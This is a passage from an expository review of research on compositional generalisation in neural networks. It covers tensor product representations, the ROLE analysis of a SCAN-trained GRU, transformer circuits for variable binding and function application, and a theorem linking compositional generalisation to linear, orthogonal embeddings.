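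The most open question is whether more varied training would help. Irie and Lake argue that incentives and practice can improve multi-step reasoning as well as systematic generalisation. The visual study by Mondorf and colleagues offers some support, since the network still scored 88.1% when they added more directions, distances and colours to both training and test.

Willkomm and colleagues reply that training a network on fgf queries would teach it one more structure, but not necessarily how to work out new ones. We could test this by training a network on many combinations of three and four functions, leaving out one arrangement. If the network then handled that arrangement as reliably as its parts, training would have produced something close to a general operation.

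## Do recurrent networks that do well on SCAN encode commands as symbols in roles?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks' outputs. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues studied the hidden activity of a small recurrent network trained on SCAN. Their results are the strongest direct evidence for the representation explanation. When they replaced the network's code for each command with a sum of parts, one for each word, the network usually still produced the right actions. They could also change one word of an encoded command by adding and subtracting vectors.

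### Fillers and roles

A recurrent network without attention has to pass the whole command from its encoder to its decoder as one vector. That vector has to differ between "jump after run" and "run after jump", which require the same actions in opposite orders. The simplest way to build it, adding up the vectors for the words, would give both commands the same vector because addition ignores order.

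In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of symbols, called fillers, each paired with a role, which is usually a position. Fillers and roles have their own vectors. The code for the whole structure S is

e(S) = Σ_k f_k ⊗ r_k,

where f_k is the vector for the k-th symbol and r_k is the vector for its role. The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second. For vectors of length two, (a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd).

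In the command "jump twice", for example, "jump" could be represented by the vector (2, 1), "twice" by (1, 3), the role of first word by (1, 1) and the role of second word by (1, −1).

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" as first word | (2, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) | (2, 2, 1, 1) |
| "Twice" as second word | (1, 3) ⊗ (1, −1) | (1, −1, 3, −3) |
| "Jump twice" | Sum of the two | (3, 1, 4, −2) |

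Both words can be recovered from the vector (3, 1, 4, −2), although it resembles neither. The averages of the first two and last two numbers give (2, 1), or "jump". Half the difference within each pair gives (1, 3), or "twice". Enyan and McCoy (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that such exact recovery is always possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

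Swapping a word is just as easy. If "run" is (0, 2), then "run" as first word is (0, 0, 2, 2). Subtracting the part for "jump" and adding the part for "run" gives

(3, 1, 4, −2) − (2, 2, 1, 1) + (0, 0, 2, 2) = (1, −1, 5, −1),

which is exactly the code for "run twice". All four numbers changed, so no single unit stored the word "jump", yet the arithmetic replaced that word and left "twice" alone.

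Such a code fits the definition of a compositional representation because "jump" contributes the same filler vector in every role and can be read or replaced separately. Smolensky argued that the parts of a tensor product also have effects of their own, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required, but Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected his solution.

### Looking for these codes in trained networks

Smolensky showed how to design a network that holds symbols. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, asked whether ordinary networks learn to represent symbols this way. They trained recurrent networks to compress up to six digits into one vector and then reproduce them. They then fitted those vectors with an explicit tensor product representation followed by a linear transformation, which can stretch and rotate the whole space.

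To judge the fit, they replaced the encoder's output with the fitted vectors and measured how often the unchanged decoder still gave the right answer, which they call the substitution accuracy. This test is more demanding than showing that a probe can find some information in the encoder's vectors, because the fitted vectors have to supply everything the decoder needs.

For a network that processed the digits from left to right, substitution accuracy was over 99% when each role gave a digit's position counted from both ends, 87% when positions were counted only from the left, and 11% when they were counted only from the right. A network with a tree-shaped design matched only roles that described positions in a tree. None of the six role schemes worked well for a third network, which processed the digits in both directions. That network also learned the task less well, reaching 83% accuracy,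 and may not have had any reliable code for order.

Researchers using this method have to guess the roles in advance. That is manageable for a list of digits, but nobody knew which roles a network might use for a command like "jump opposite left after walk thrice".

### A second network that learns the roles

Soulos and colleagues therefore built ROLE, a network that learns the roles itself. They used it to analyse a GRU with 100 hidden units and no attention, which was trained on SCAN's random split and got 98.47% of the test commands right. Leaving out attention ensured that one vector held the whole command, and Lake and Baroni had found that GRUs and LSTMs did not need it on this split.

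ROLE contains an LSTM that processes the command and gives each word weights over 50 role vectors. The word's role is the weighted sum of those vectors. ROLE then forms the tensor product of each word's vector with its role, adds the products and applies a linear transformation. Training adjusts the word vectors, role vectors, weights and transformation together to bring the result as close as possible to the GRU's vector for the command. A penalty pushes the weights towards one role per word and at most one word per role.

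The table shows the substitution accuracy for the learned roles and for six schemes that the researchers wrote by hand.

| How each word gets its role | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, with mixtures of roles | 94.83% |
| Learned, one role per word, other vectors fitted again | 92.44% |
| Learned, one role per word, nothing fitted again | 81.71% |
| The words on either side | 44.00% |
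| Position from both ends | 10.72% |
| Position from the right | 6.96% |
| Position from the left | 6.68% |
| The same role for every word | 4.52% |
| Position in a tree | 4.31% |

The best result is close to the GRU's accuracy of 98.47%. Soulos and colleagues conclude that the network's compositional behaviour relies on compositional representations, and they stress that this outcome was not guaranteed. The GRU had no built-in preference for such representations, and a sum of word-role pairs fits its vectors badly if the roles are wrong. Having many roles is not enough either, since the scheme based on neighbouring words has far more roles than ROLE ended up using but reached only 44%.

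### The learned roles

ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles. Soulos and colleagues examined its assignments for the training commands and wrote 47 conditions that predict them. In 98.7% of SCAN's 20,910 commands, the conditions give every word the same role that ROLE does, and they are equally accurate on training and test commands. For "jump around left after walk thrice", they give the following roles, where the numbers are only labels.

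| Word | Role | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| jump | 11 | First word of the part before "after" |
| around | 36 | Second-to-last word of that part |
| left | 8 | Last word of that part |
| after | 17 | The connecting word, if no other word has role 17 |
| walk | 4 | Second-to-last word of the part following "after" |
| thrice | 46 | Last word of that part |

Many of these roles make sense for the task. Role 30 occurs only with the word "and", and role 17 occurs only in commands that contain "after". A decoder could use these two roles to tell whether a command has one part or two, and which part to carry out first. The last word of each part has its own role, which is useful because "twice" and "thrice" can appear only there. Soulos and colleagues note that the decoder may not work this way. They analysed the encoding it receives and left its operations for later research.

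Other conditions are harder to explain. "Jump" has role 17 in "run after jump around left" but role 4 in "run after jump around right". SCAN's rules treat left and right alike, so a code that followed those rules would not need different roles for the verb.

Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is convoluted, but point out that it could have been far more so. SCAN's commands contain 151,688 words in total, and a separate condition for each word in each context would require that many conditions. They think the much smaller number of conditions in the scheme helps explain why the GRU does so well on new commands from the random split. They hypothesise that systematic generalisation requires a simple, highly compositional role scheme, and suggest that this scheme's remaining oddities may explain why networks like this fail on harder splits.

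### Changing a command by arithmetic

Soulos and colleagues also tested whether each word's part of the vector has its own effect on the output, which a good fit to the whole vector does not show. Much as in the swap of "jump" for "run" above, they edited the GRU's vectors by subtracting ROLE's vector for one word in its role and adding the vector for another word of the same grammatical type. They then passed the result to the GRU's decoder.

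In one example, they began with "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and made five changes in a row to the same vector:

| Change | Command the vector should now represent |
|---|---|
| "run" to "look" | look left twice after jump opposite right thrice |
| "jump" to "walk" | look left twice after walk opposite right thrice |
| "left" to "right" | look right twice after walk opposite right thrice |
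| "twice" to "thrice" | look right thrice after walk opposite right thrice |
| "opposite" to "around" | look right thrice after walk around right thrice |

The decoder produced the right actions after every change. The original command requires 13 actions and the last one requires 30, so replacing "opposite" with "around" had the large effect it should.

Soulos and colleagues report in a workshop version of the paper that accuracy stayed above 83% however many random edits of this kind they made in a row, compared with 98.5% for unedited vectors. This is much stronger evidence than the fit alone, because if the parts existed only in the researchers' description, subtracting one and adding another should usually have produced nonsense or left the output unchanged.

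Some edits were more complicated than the one in the example. Soulos and colleagues never replaced "and" or "after", because those words affect the roles of many others. When a different substitution changed other words' roles, they updated those roles too. For example, under their conditions, "walk" has role 17 and "opposite" has role 10 in "run after walk opposite right twice", but the two words exchange roles if "thrice" replaces "twice". The part for "twice" can be replaced, but it isn't fully separate from the parts for "walk" and "opposite", which have to change with it.

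Every edit also turned one SCAN command into another, and the GRU's training data included about four in five SCAN commands. The decoder therefore usually received a vector close to one it had learned to decode.

### How much structure comes from ROLE itself?

ROLE is a trained network too, and it might supply some of the structure it appears to find. The concern is greatest when it can mix roles freely. Its LSTM has access to the entire command, so the mixture it computes for one word could carry a lot of information about all the others. The result would still have the form of a tensor product, but the LSTM would have computed most of the structure.

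The version with one role per word largely answers this objection. With 16 roles, the choice of role for each word can carry at most four bits of information about the rest of the command, and substitution accuracy was still 92.44%. The role of "walk" can still depend on whether the command ends in "twice" or "thrice", but these dependencies are limited and can be seen in the 47 conditions.

The lower figure of 81.71% comes from forcing one role per word without refitting the other vectors, and has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points across runs. Soulos and colleagues expected a drop because ROLE was not trained under these conditions. The drop still means that the mixtures of roles mattered to the original fit.

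They also tested ROLE on two networks whose true roles they knew, because they had built them with explicit tensor products. ROLE recovered left-to-right positions perfectly. For positions in a tree, it nearly matched the network's accuracy (98.61% against 98.62%) but recovered the roles less cleanly, scoring 0.815 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. So learned roles can work almost perfectly without exactly matching the roles that the network uses.

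ROLE does not find convincing structure in every network. Soulos and colleagues applied it to four models that turn English sentences into vectors, and compared its error with that of a scheme that ignores word order by giving every word the same role.

| Sentence model | Error with learned roles, compared with ignoring order |
|---|---|
| Stanford sentiment model | 41% lower |
| SPINN | 21% lower |
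| InferSent | 7% lower |
| Skip-thought | 5% higher |

They cautiously conclude that the results provide no evidence that these models rely on compositional representations. McCoy and colleagues reached a similar view of the same four models in 2018 using hand-written roles, and suggested that each model encoded a bag of words plus incomplete information about structure.

This negative result makes the SCAN result more believable, because it shows that the method can find almost no structure in a network. It also suggests that networks learn to represent structure when their task requires it. InferSent and SPINN were trained to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, and simple models that ignore word order do very well at that task, but SCAN commands can't be translated without using word order.

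### Does "jump" contribute the same thing in every role?

In Smolensky's formula, "jump" has the same vector in every role. But a fitted tensor product can satisfy the formula without any real sharing between roles, and neither the single-role version nor the edits address this weakness. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the vectors for fillers and roles are long enough, the final linear transformation can give every pair of filler and role its own unrelated vector.

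ROLE used filler vectors of length 100 for SCAN's 13 words and role vectors of length 50 for its 50 roles. With 16 roles in use, there are at most 13 × 16 = 208 word-role pairs, and the vectors were long enough that ROLE could in principle have learned a separate entry for each. "Jump" in role 11 and "jump" in role 4 might then have nothing in common, like the unrelated features "John as the lover" and "John as the beloved" that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected.

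A list of 208 unrelated vectors, one for each pair of word and role, could produce all the results above. Substitution accuracy would be high because the sum of the vectors for a command would still match the GRU's vector. The edits would also work, because they subtract and add vectors for whole pairs, such as "opposite" in role 17. Soulos and colleagues showed that the GRU's code is close to a sum of contributions from each word in its position. This rules out a code with an unrelated vector for each of the 102 phrases from which SCAN builds its commands, but it doesn't establish that a word contributes the same component wherever it appears.

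Whether a network has one reusable vector for each word or a list of word-role pairs hardly matters on the random split, where training covers nearly every word in nearly every position. It matters a great deal on the add-jump split, which recurrent networks fail. By the 47 conditions, "jump" has role 46 when it stands alone but role 4 in "jump twice". A network with a reusable vector for "jump" could combine it with role 4, whereas a network with a list of pairs would have no entry for that combination. A network trained on the add-jump split might develop different roles, and Soulos and colleagues did not analyse one. But their findings are compatible with a network that encodes familiar pairs systematically and still has no useful code for a new pair.

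### Leaving pairs out of the analysis

In the 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues tested for sharing by fitting tensor products to the vectors of trained networks with certain pairs left out, such as the letter C in third position. They then checked whether the fitted model could predict the network's vectors for sequences containing those pairs. This should work only if the network's code for C in third position is related to its codes for C elsewhere and for other letters in third position.

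They compared the results with the best score possible without sharing. If a sequence has n unfamiliar pairs, a model could place all the other letters correctly and guess the order of the remaining n, with a 1 in n! chance of being right. With two unfamiliar pairs, that chance is 50%.

For GRUs that had learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, the fitted models scored 98%, 100% and 88% on sequences with two unfamiliar pairs. These scores come from the data used to tune the fit, but the models also scored well above chance on separate test sequences with more unfamiliar pairs. The codes in these recurrent networks therefore seem to share components across positions.

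McCoy and colleagues usually needed a penalty that encouraged the fitted model to use fewer dimensions. Without it, the scores for copying and interleaving fell to 77% and 70%. In tests on three large language models, with five unfamiliar pairs, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. To check whether the penalty itself created the sharing, they also tried the method on artificial codes whose structure they knew. The method generalised to new pairs only when the code had shared parts.

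These results show that an ordinary fit can reveal little about sharing. ROLE's penalty applied to how words and roles were matched and did not limit the number of dimensions. Soulos and colleagues left no pairs out of their SCAN analysis, so it is unknown whether their GRU would pass this test.

McCoy and colleagues also found tensor product structure in simple feedforward networks, transformers and seven large language models. In one of the language models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, edits like those on SCAN had the intended effect 90.3% of the time, averaged over 31 types of edit. McCoy and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly.

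### Compositional codes without compositional generalisation

Even the test with omitted pairs does not show that a network can handle new combinations, because McCoy and colleagues left the pairs out of their own analysis but not out of the networks' training. A network's code may be perfectly regular for every pair it was trained on and still be poor for a new pair.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their findings seem to conflict with the long record of failures on benchmarks. On COGS, for example, networks trained on the word "hedgehog" only as a subject often make mistakes when it is an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional codes only for the combinations they encounter.

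To show how this could happen, McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word from large amounts of text. They assume for the sake of argument that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to the vector for "queen", a well-known result that other researchers have questioned. Word2vec keeps a separate table entry for each word, so if "queen" never appeared in the training text, its vector would stay at an arbitrary value and the sum would no longer come out close to it. The regularity would still hold among the other words, but word2vec would have no way to extend it to "queen".

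It is still unclear whether this explains why recurrent networks fail on SCAN. McCoy and colleagues mention only one earlier study that applied the method to SCAN, by Soulos and colleagues, and none that applied it to a network that succeeds on a harder split. If Soulos and colleagues are right that systematic generalisation depends on simpler roles, a network that passes the add-jump test should need far fewer than 47 conditions. Its code for "jump" in "jump twice" should also be predictable from its codes for "jump" alone and for other verbs before "twice".

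## What procedure does a small transformer follow when it answers correctly?

Soulos and colleagues analysed the code that a recurrent network passes to its decoder, but did not establish what the decoder does with it. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) traced how a small transformer trained on artificial languages produces its answers. It found that the network uses positions to work out which argument each colour in an example's answer came from, and then to put the new colours in the same places. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) added a second network and further tests.

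### The task

Each episode has three or four symbols that stand for colours and two to four that stand for functions, and their meanings change from episode to episode. A function takes one or two arguments, each a single symbol, and outputs two to five colours. Every question applies only one function. This makes the task simpler than the one Lake and Baroni used for MLC, where functions can also take longer phrases and a question can contain several functions.

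The network has two encoder layers and two decoder layers, with eight attention heads in each layer. Tang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 episodes and tested it on 2,000 others. Its accuracy was 98% in the 2025 paper and 94% in the 2026 version. No test episode repeated a full combination of colours and functions from a training episode, but parts of a combination could recur.

The functions almost certainly recurred, because the training episodes define at least 20,000 of them and there are only 60 ways to fill two to five places with two arguments. A network could therefore score well either by following the pattern shown in the example or by recognising a pattern it had already seen in training. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which it does.

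### Where to look and what to copy

A transformer represents each token of its input (here a symbol, a colour or a separator) by a vector, which starts as the sum of a code for the token and a code for its position. Attention heads move information between tokens. From each token's vector, a head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The weight that token i gives to token j is

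w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, and d is the length of these vectors, which is 16 in this network. The weights for each token i add up to 1. The head then adds up the values of all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight, and writes a transformed version of the result into token i's vector.

Queries and keys determine how much weight token i gives each token, and values determine what it copies. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, we can say that token i attends to that token and copies information from it, which may be the token's position, its identity, or both.

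### One episode in five steps

Suppose the question is "C S D" and the examples are A = red, B = blue, C = yellow, D = pink and A S B = red red blue. (A real episode would have at least one more function.) S gives its first argument twice and then its second, so the answer is yellow yellow pink.

| Step | What happens in this episode |
|---|---|
| 1. Mark each symbol's position in the question | The C in "C = yellow" attends to the C in the question and copies its position, 1. The D in "D = pink" copies position 3. |
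| 2. Pass the position to the paired colour | Yellow attends to C and receives position 1. Pink attends to D and receives position 3. |
| 3. Mark where each colour in the example's answer came from | In "A S B = red red blue", both reds attend to A and receive position 1. Blue attends to B and receives position 3. |
| 4. Scan the example's answer in order | The decoder's start marker attends to the first red and copies its position, 1. |
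| 5. Fetch the colour with the matching position | The start marker attends to yellow, which also has position 1, and the network outputs yellow. |

The decoder then repeats the last two steps. The second red also has position 1, so the network outputs yellow again. Blue has position 3, so the third colour is pink.

Step 3 needs two heads because the network's position codes count from the start of the whole input. If we write out this episode with the question first and a separator between examples, A, S and B are tokens 21, 22 and 23. One head gives each colour in the example's answer the position of its own symbol, and a second gives each colour the position of S. Red receives 21 and 22, which places its symbol just before S, and blue receives 23 and 22, which places its symbol just after. Tang and colleagues propose that the network compares the two numbers to find the argument's place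 relative to S.

The procedure uses all four layers. Step 1 takes place in the first encoder layer, steps 2 and 3 in the second, step 4 in the first decoder layer and step 5 in the second.

### How they traced the circuit

Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by measuring how much each decoder head raised the score of the correct colour. The head that carries out step 5 contributed most. For each of the first three colours of an answer, it attended most strongly, in more than 90% of cases, to the colour the network was about to produce. Two other heads partly took over for later colours.

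They then used path patching to find which heads supply this target head with information. They ran the network normally and stored its activity. They then replaced one earlier head's output with its average over many inputs, kept every other direct input to the target head at its stored value, and measured how the target head changed. By chaining these tests, they could trace information through several heads in a row.

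The researchers tested the heads in two ways because each test can miss something. Averaging out all heads but one reveals a head that is sufficient by itself, even if others carry the same information. This fails for step 3, where two heads supply different halves of what the network needs, so they had to average out one head at a time and look for the largest drop in performance.

The researchers also checked what information the heads passed on. The vectors written in steps 1 and 2 clustered by position in the question. When they averaged out the main head for step 1 and another with a similar function, the clusters at step 2 disappeared. The two heads of step 3 were likewise enough to supply the positions from the example without any other encoder head, and averaging out either one disrupted them.

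### Editing the addresses

If positions work as addresses, swapping two of them should swap the colours the network fetches. In our episode, giving yellow position 3 and pink position 1 should turn "yellow yellow pink" into "pink pink yellow". Tang and colleagues made this kind of swap at step 1, where positions from the question enter the circuit, and froze the activity that carries positions from the example. The head for step 5 then shifted its attention to the other colour, as they had predicted. Shuffling the positions at random did not produce this shift.

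The effect on the answers was weaker. The scores of the correct colours fell and those of the exchanged colours rose, but accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that several heads do each job, so removing any single head hardly lowers accuracy. Some of the other heads do have similar attention patterns, but the researchers did not edit all of them at once, so a different procedure may account for some of the remaining correct answers. They also left out the feedforward blocks between the attention layers, because earlier research had found these less relevant to similar tasks.

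Tang and colleagues also found this circuit in another network, which had three encoder and three decoder layers and four heads per layer. They trained it on functions with up to five arguments and answers of up to 16 colours, and it scored 96.0%. It had the same kinds of heads, except that a single head did two of the jobs.

### What the network knows about a function

Other researchers have found that transformers can represent an operation as a pattern of activity called a function vector. Tang and colleagues looked for function vectors by training linear probes to identify the function in use from activity at every layer and token position. The probes did no better than chance. A linear probe could miss a more complicated code, but the circuit doesn't need to encode the function, because the example's answer already contains the pattern "first argument twice, then second" and the network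 follows it one colour at a time.

This makes sense because S meant something different in every training episode. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports a similar result for transformers trained on algebra problems whose symbols had no fixed meaning. These transformers learned to manipulate the symbols without referring to what they stood for, whereas networks trained on symbols with fixed meanings usually develop geometric codes for them. The kind of representation a network develops therefore seems to depend on what its training task requires.

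For the arguments of a function, the circuit supports the representation explanation. The network represents a colour's identity and its position as separate components. Researchers can change the position without changing the colour, and any colour can take any position. Tang and colleagues compare this to the fillers and roles of symbolic theories. The network gets new assignments of symbols right by applying a reusable operation to them, without relying on which answers are likely.

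The support is weaker for the functions themselves. The network handles them all with one operation, doing to the new arguments what the example did to the old ones. This works only if the question has the expected form. When Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol to the front, from "A S B" to "S A B", accuracy dropped to chance. The circuit suggests a reason. If the network identifies the third-place argument as the one just after S, it would wrongly treat A in "S A B" as that argument.

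*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) treats filling in a demonstrated pattern as symbol processing and shows how a transformer can do it. In its main illustration, the demonstration turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)". This gives a template with slots for the verb and the two noun phrases, which a new sentence can fill with "chased", "my big dog" and "a small black cat". By this standard, the circuit of Tang and colleagues is also symbolic, but each of its slots holds only one symbol, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn required operations that also work on complex phrases.

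### Why substitution could fail on nested functions

The difference matters when one function applies to the result of another. Suppose the question is "C S D S B", grouped as (C S D) S B. The inner part gives yellow yellow pink, and S should repeat that phrase and then add blue. But step 5 can only fetch a colour from a position in the input, and "yellow yellow pink" is not in the input. A network with this circuit would first have to work out the inner result and store it at a position of its own, and the circuit has no steps for doing so.

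Even with slots wide enough for phrases, such a network could answer the inner question, and the outer one if given the inner result, yet still fail on the whole question. The MLC transformer failed this way when two familiar rules appeared in one question. Linking the two findings is an inference, because Tang and colleagues studied a different, smaller network trained on a simpler task and never gave it nested questions.

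Another result from the MLC transformer fits the same account. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, the transformer answered 89.9% to 100% of new questions correctly when the examples included a question with the same two functions in the same order. It was much less reliable when the examples showed only the opposite order. Willkomm and colleagues also interpret their results as substitution into demonstrated structures.

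The MLC transformer can't be using only the circuit that Tang and colleagues found. It often reversed phrases of several words, which the circuit's one-symbol slots do not allow, and it correctly answered every question in which the same reversing function appeared three times. It may have addresses for whole phrases, or a separate method for reversing a list. To find out, researchers would have to trace its activity on these questions. Willkomm and colleagues note that the circuit covers only one function application, and warn that an intervention can succeed without revealing the mechanism a network uses.

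### Transformers that pass results from one step to the next

Transformers can learn to use the result of one step in another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer to find the value of a variable in short programs, such as the value of z in b = 8, q = b, z = q. The programs also contained irrelevant assignments, and the chain to the answer had one to four links. The network answered correctly on more than 99.9% of new programs.

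To see how, the researchers ran each program a second time with a different starting number and copied parts of the resulting activity into the original run. In programs that a simple shortcut could not solve, the number passed from one assignment to the next in successive layers, and one attention head helped with both the second and third links. The researchers also found separate parts of the activity for numbers and for variable names. Swapping these parts between programs had the predicted effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names.

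This chain of lookups is closer to nesting than anything in the circuit of Tang and colleagues, because each lookup's result becomes the input to the next. It also shows that the transformer design allows such chains. However, the training data included chains of every length in the test, so the results do not show whether the network could follow a fifth link.

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) held out combinations more strictly. They gave a two-layer transformer assignments such as c = 1 and then a sum such as c + 3, with totals that wrap around at 59 as hours do on a clock. They removed about 30% of number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. The network still got 99.4% of the sums with held-out pairs right, and 99.6% of the sums where a variable appeared on a side it had never been on in training.

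One part of the network finds the two numbers, whether they are written in the sum or assigned to variables, and the same module then adds them in either case. Just before the addition, the network's activity for "b = 3, b + 4" is nearly the same as for "3 + 4". When Exoo and colleagues ran the addition module by itself on all pairs of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. This fits the representation explanation well, since the same operation applies to a number wherever it came from.

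The sharing depended on training. The network handled sums of two variables reliably only if they were at least about a fifth as common in training as sums of plain numbers. It was also slow to treat all variables alike. About 9,000 training steps after it had learned to look up variables in general, it still failed on sums with b on the held-out side, and in another training run k lagged behind. Similar accidents of training may explain the colour differences that Goodale and Mascarenhas found. The arrangement is always one round of lookup followed by one addition, so the network never has to add a third number to a total it has just computed.

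### General procedures alongside shortcuts

A network can have a general procedure and still use a simpler one for many of its answers. Early in training, the network that followed chains of assignments learned to answer with the number on the first or second line of the program, which gave it 56% accuracy. It later learned to follow the chains, but when the answer was on the first line, the finished network usually still took it directly from there.

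Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, found a similar mixture in a test of new sentence structures. They trained transformers with three encoder and three decoder layers to translate English into Japanese or into logical forms. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The full networks got 47.0% of the translations and 55.3% of the logical forms right.

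Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a better subnetwork by switching off some of the connections and leaving the rest unchanged. The resulting subnetworks scored 91.4% and 91.2%. Because the search used examples of the new structure, these scores show that the trained network contained a useful procedure, but not that it would have used that procedure on its own.

Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from the subnetworks' activity to find out what the subnetworks used. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the subnetworks depended on sentence structure. But accuracy fell much less when they removed only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects. A fully compositional procedure should have failed completely, because it would need that information for every one of these test sentences. Kumon and Yanaka conclude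 that the subnetworks were partly using a non-compositional solution. In translation, the networks learned this solution early in training and kept it, while the part that depended on grammar continued to improve.

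## Does success on unseen combinations require a compositional representation?

Tracing circuits shows how one network at a time reaches its answers, whereas a theorem could show that any network that handles unseen combinations must represent its inputs in a certain way. If such a theorem applied to benchmarks like SCAN, a high score would be enough to establish the representation explanation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) comes closest, but its theorem concerns networks that turn images into vectors and assumes much more than a high score.

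### The theorem

In this setting, every image has a value for each of k concepts, such as colour and shape. An encoder turns the image into a vector, called an embedding. For each concept, a linear readout scores every possible value and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, plus a constant. The encoder stays fixed, while the readout learns from a training set that contains only some combinations of values. A rule specifies which training sets are valid, and the system must meet three conditions.

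| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Divisibility | For every combination of values, the readout assigns some region of the embedding space to that combination |
| Transferability | After training on any valid set, the readout classifies every combination correctly |
| Stability | Readouts trained on different valid sets give the same probabilities for every image |

Divisibility is easy to satisfy. Three concepts with 12 values each have 1,728 combinations, and a three-dimensional space can hold a separate region for each combination. The other two conditions are much more restrictive.

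The theorem applies to concepts with two values each and to readouts trained by gradient descent on a standard classification loss. The valid training sets can be all those with just over half of the combinations (2^(k−1) + 1 out of 2^k). They can also be all those made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. If the three conditions hold, the embedding of a combination c must be a sum of one vector per concept,

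z_c = u_{1,c₁} + u_{2,c₂} + … + u_{k,c_k},

where u_{i,c_i} depends only on the value of concept i. The differences u_{i,1} − u_{i,0} and u_{j,1} − u_{j,0} must also be orthogonal (at right angles) for any two different concepts i and j. The sum has the same form as a tensor product representation, with concepts in place of roles.

### Four points in a plane

To illustrate the result with two concepts, colour and shape, suppose the encoder places a red square at (0, 0), a blue square at (2, 0), a red circle at (0, 3) and a blue circle at (2, 3). These points form a rectangle, so changing red to blue always adds (2, 0), and changing a square to a circle always adds (0, 3).

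Any three of the four points are a valid training set. If we leave out the blue circle, gradient descent tends towards the boundaries with the widest margins, which are the line x = 1 for colour and the line y = 1.5 for shape. Both put the blue circle on the correct side. Leaving out a different point gives the same two boundaries, so the readouts classify the held-out point correctly whichever one it is.

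If the encoder places the blue circle at (3, 3) instead, the points no longer form a rectangle, but a readout trained on any three of them still classifies the fourth correctly. The boundaries do move, though. The colour boundary is x = 1 if training omits the blue circle and x = 1.5 if it omits the blue square, so the two readouts give different probabilities for the same image. Without the stability condition, then, perfect accuracy from every valid training set does not guarantee that the points form a rectangle.

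The proof depends on stability. When training omits the blue circle, the blue square is the only blue example, so it must lie on the edge of the margin, and the same holds for the blue circle when training omits the blue square. If the two readouts are identical, as stability requires, both blue points are equally far from the boundary, so the colour score does not depend on shape. Uselis and colleagues then show that the shortest line between the two classes joins images that differ only in colour. The change from red to blue is therefore the same vector for both shapes, and it is orthogonal to the change in shape because shape does not affect the colour score.

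### Partial factorisation in image models

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in three families of trained image models. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINO learned from images alone. The researchers estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging the embeddings of all images with that value. They then calculated how much of the embeddings' variation, within the directions that linear probes used, was explained by sums of these vectors.

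The sums explained about 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions for different concepts were close to orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, versus 0.32 in an untrained network. Directions within a single concept had a similarity of about 0.54.

The researchers also trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on another 10%. In all three datasets compared this way, models whose embeddings were closer to sums of concept vectors had higher accuracy on the unseen combinations. The theory predicts this, but linear probes work best on embeddings with simple linear structure, so we would expect some correlation even if the models never used the concept vectors. The theorem also describes a perfect system, so it does not establish how much factorisation a model needs to reach, for example,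 80% accuracy.

### Why one good score is not enough

A benchmark usually has one fixed split. In the rectangle example, a test that always leaves out the blue circle requires only that the blue circle's embedding lie to the right of x = 1 and above y = 1.5. An embedding at (2, 3), (3, 3) or (50, 2) would pass. The theorem's conclusion depends on success from every valid training set, and there can be many of these. With four two-valued concepts, there are 11,440 ways to choose nine of the 16 combinations.

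Training on more splits would not fully solve the problem, because the theorem keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the readout. In most SCAN experiments, the whole network learns from one split's training set, so a different split would produce a different encoder. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theory and practice. They also call stability an idealisation that real systems may satisfy only approximately.

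The theorem also assumes a linear readout. Uselis and colleagues treat any nonlinear layers before the readout as part of the encoder, so the theorem applies only to the last of these layers. Colour and shape could be thoroughly mixed in every earlier layer. Some restriction on the readout is necessary, because a powerful enough readout could memorise the right answer for each embedding and make almost any encoder look compositional.

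The theorem also leaves out much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by structure. A list of concept values does not specify which attribute belongs to which object. For example, a red square beside a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as a blue square beside a red circle. Similarly, a model can detect a cat and a person in a picture of a person on a cat without representing which is on top.

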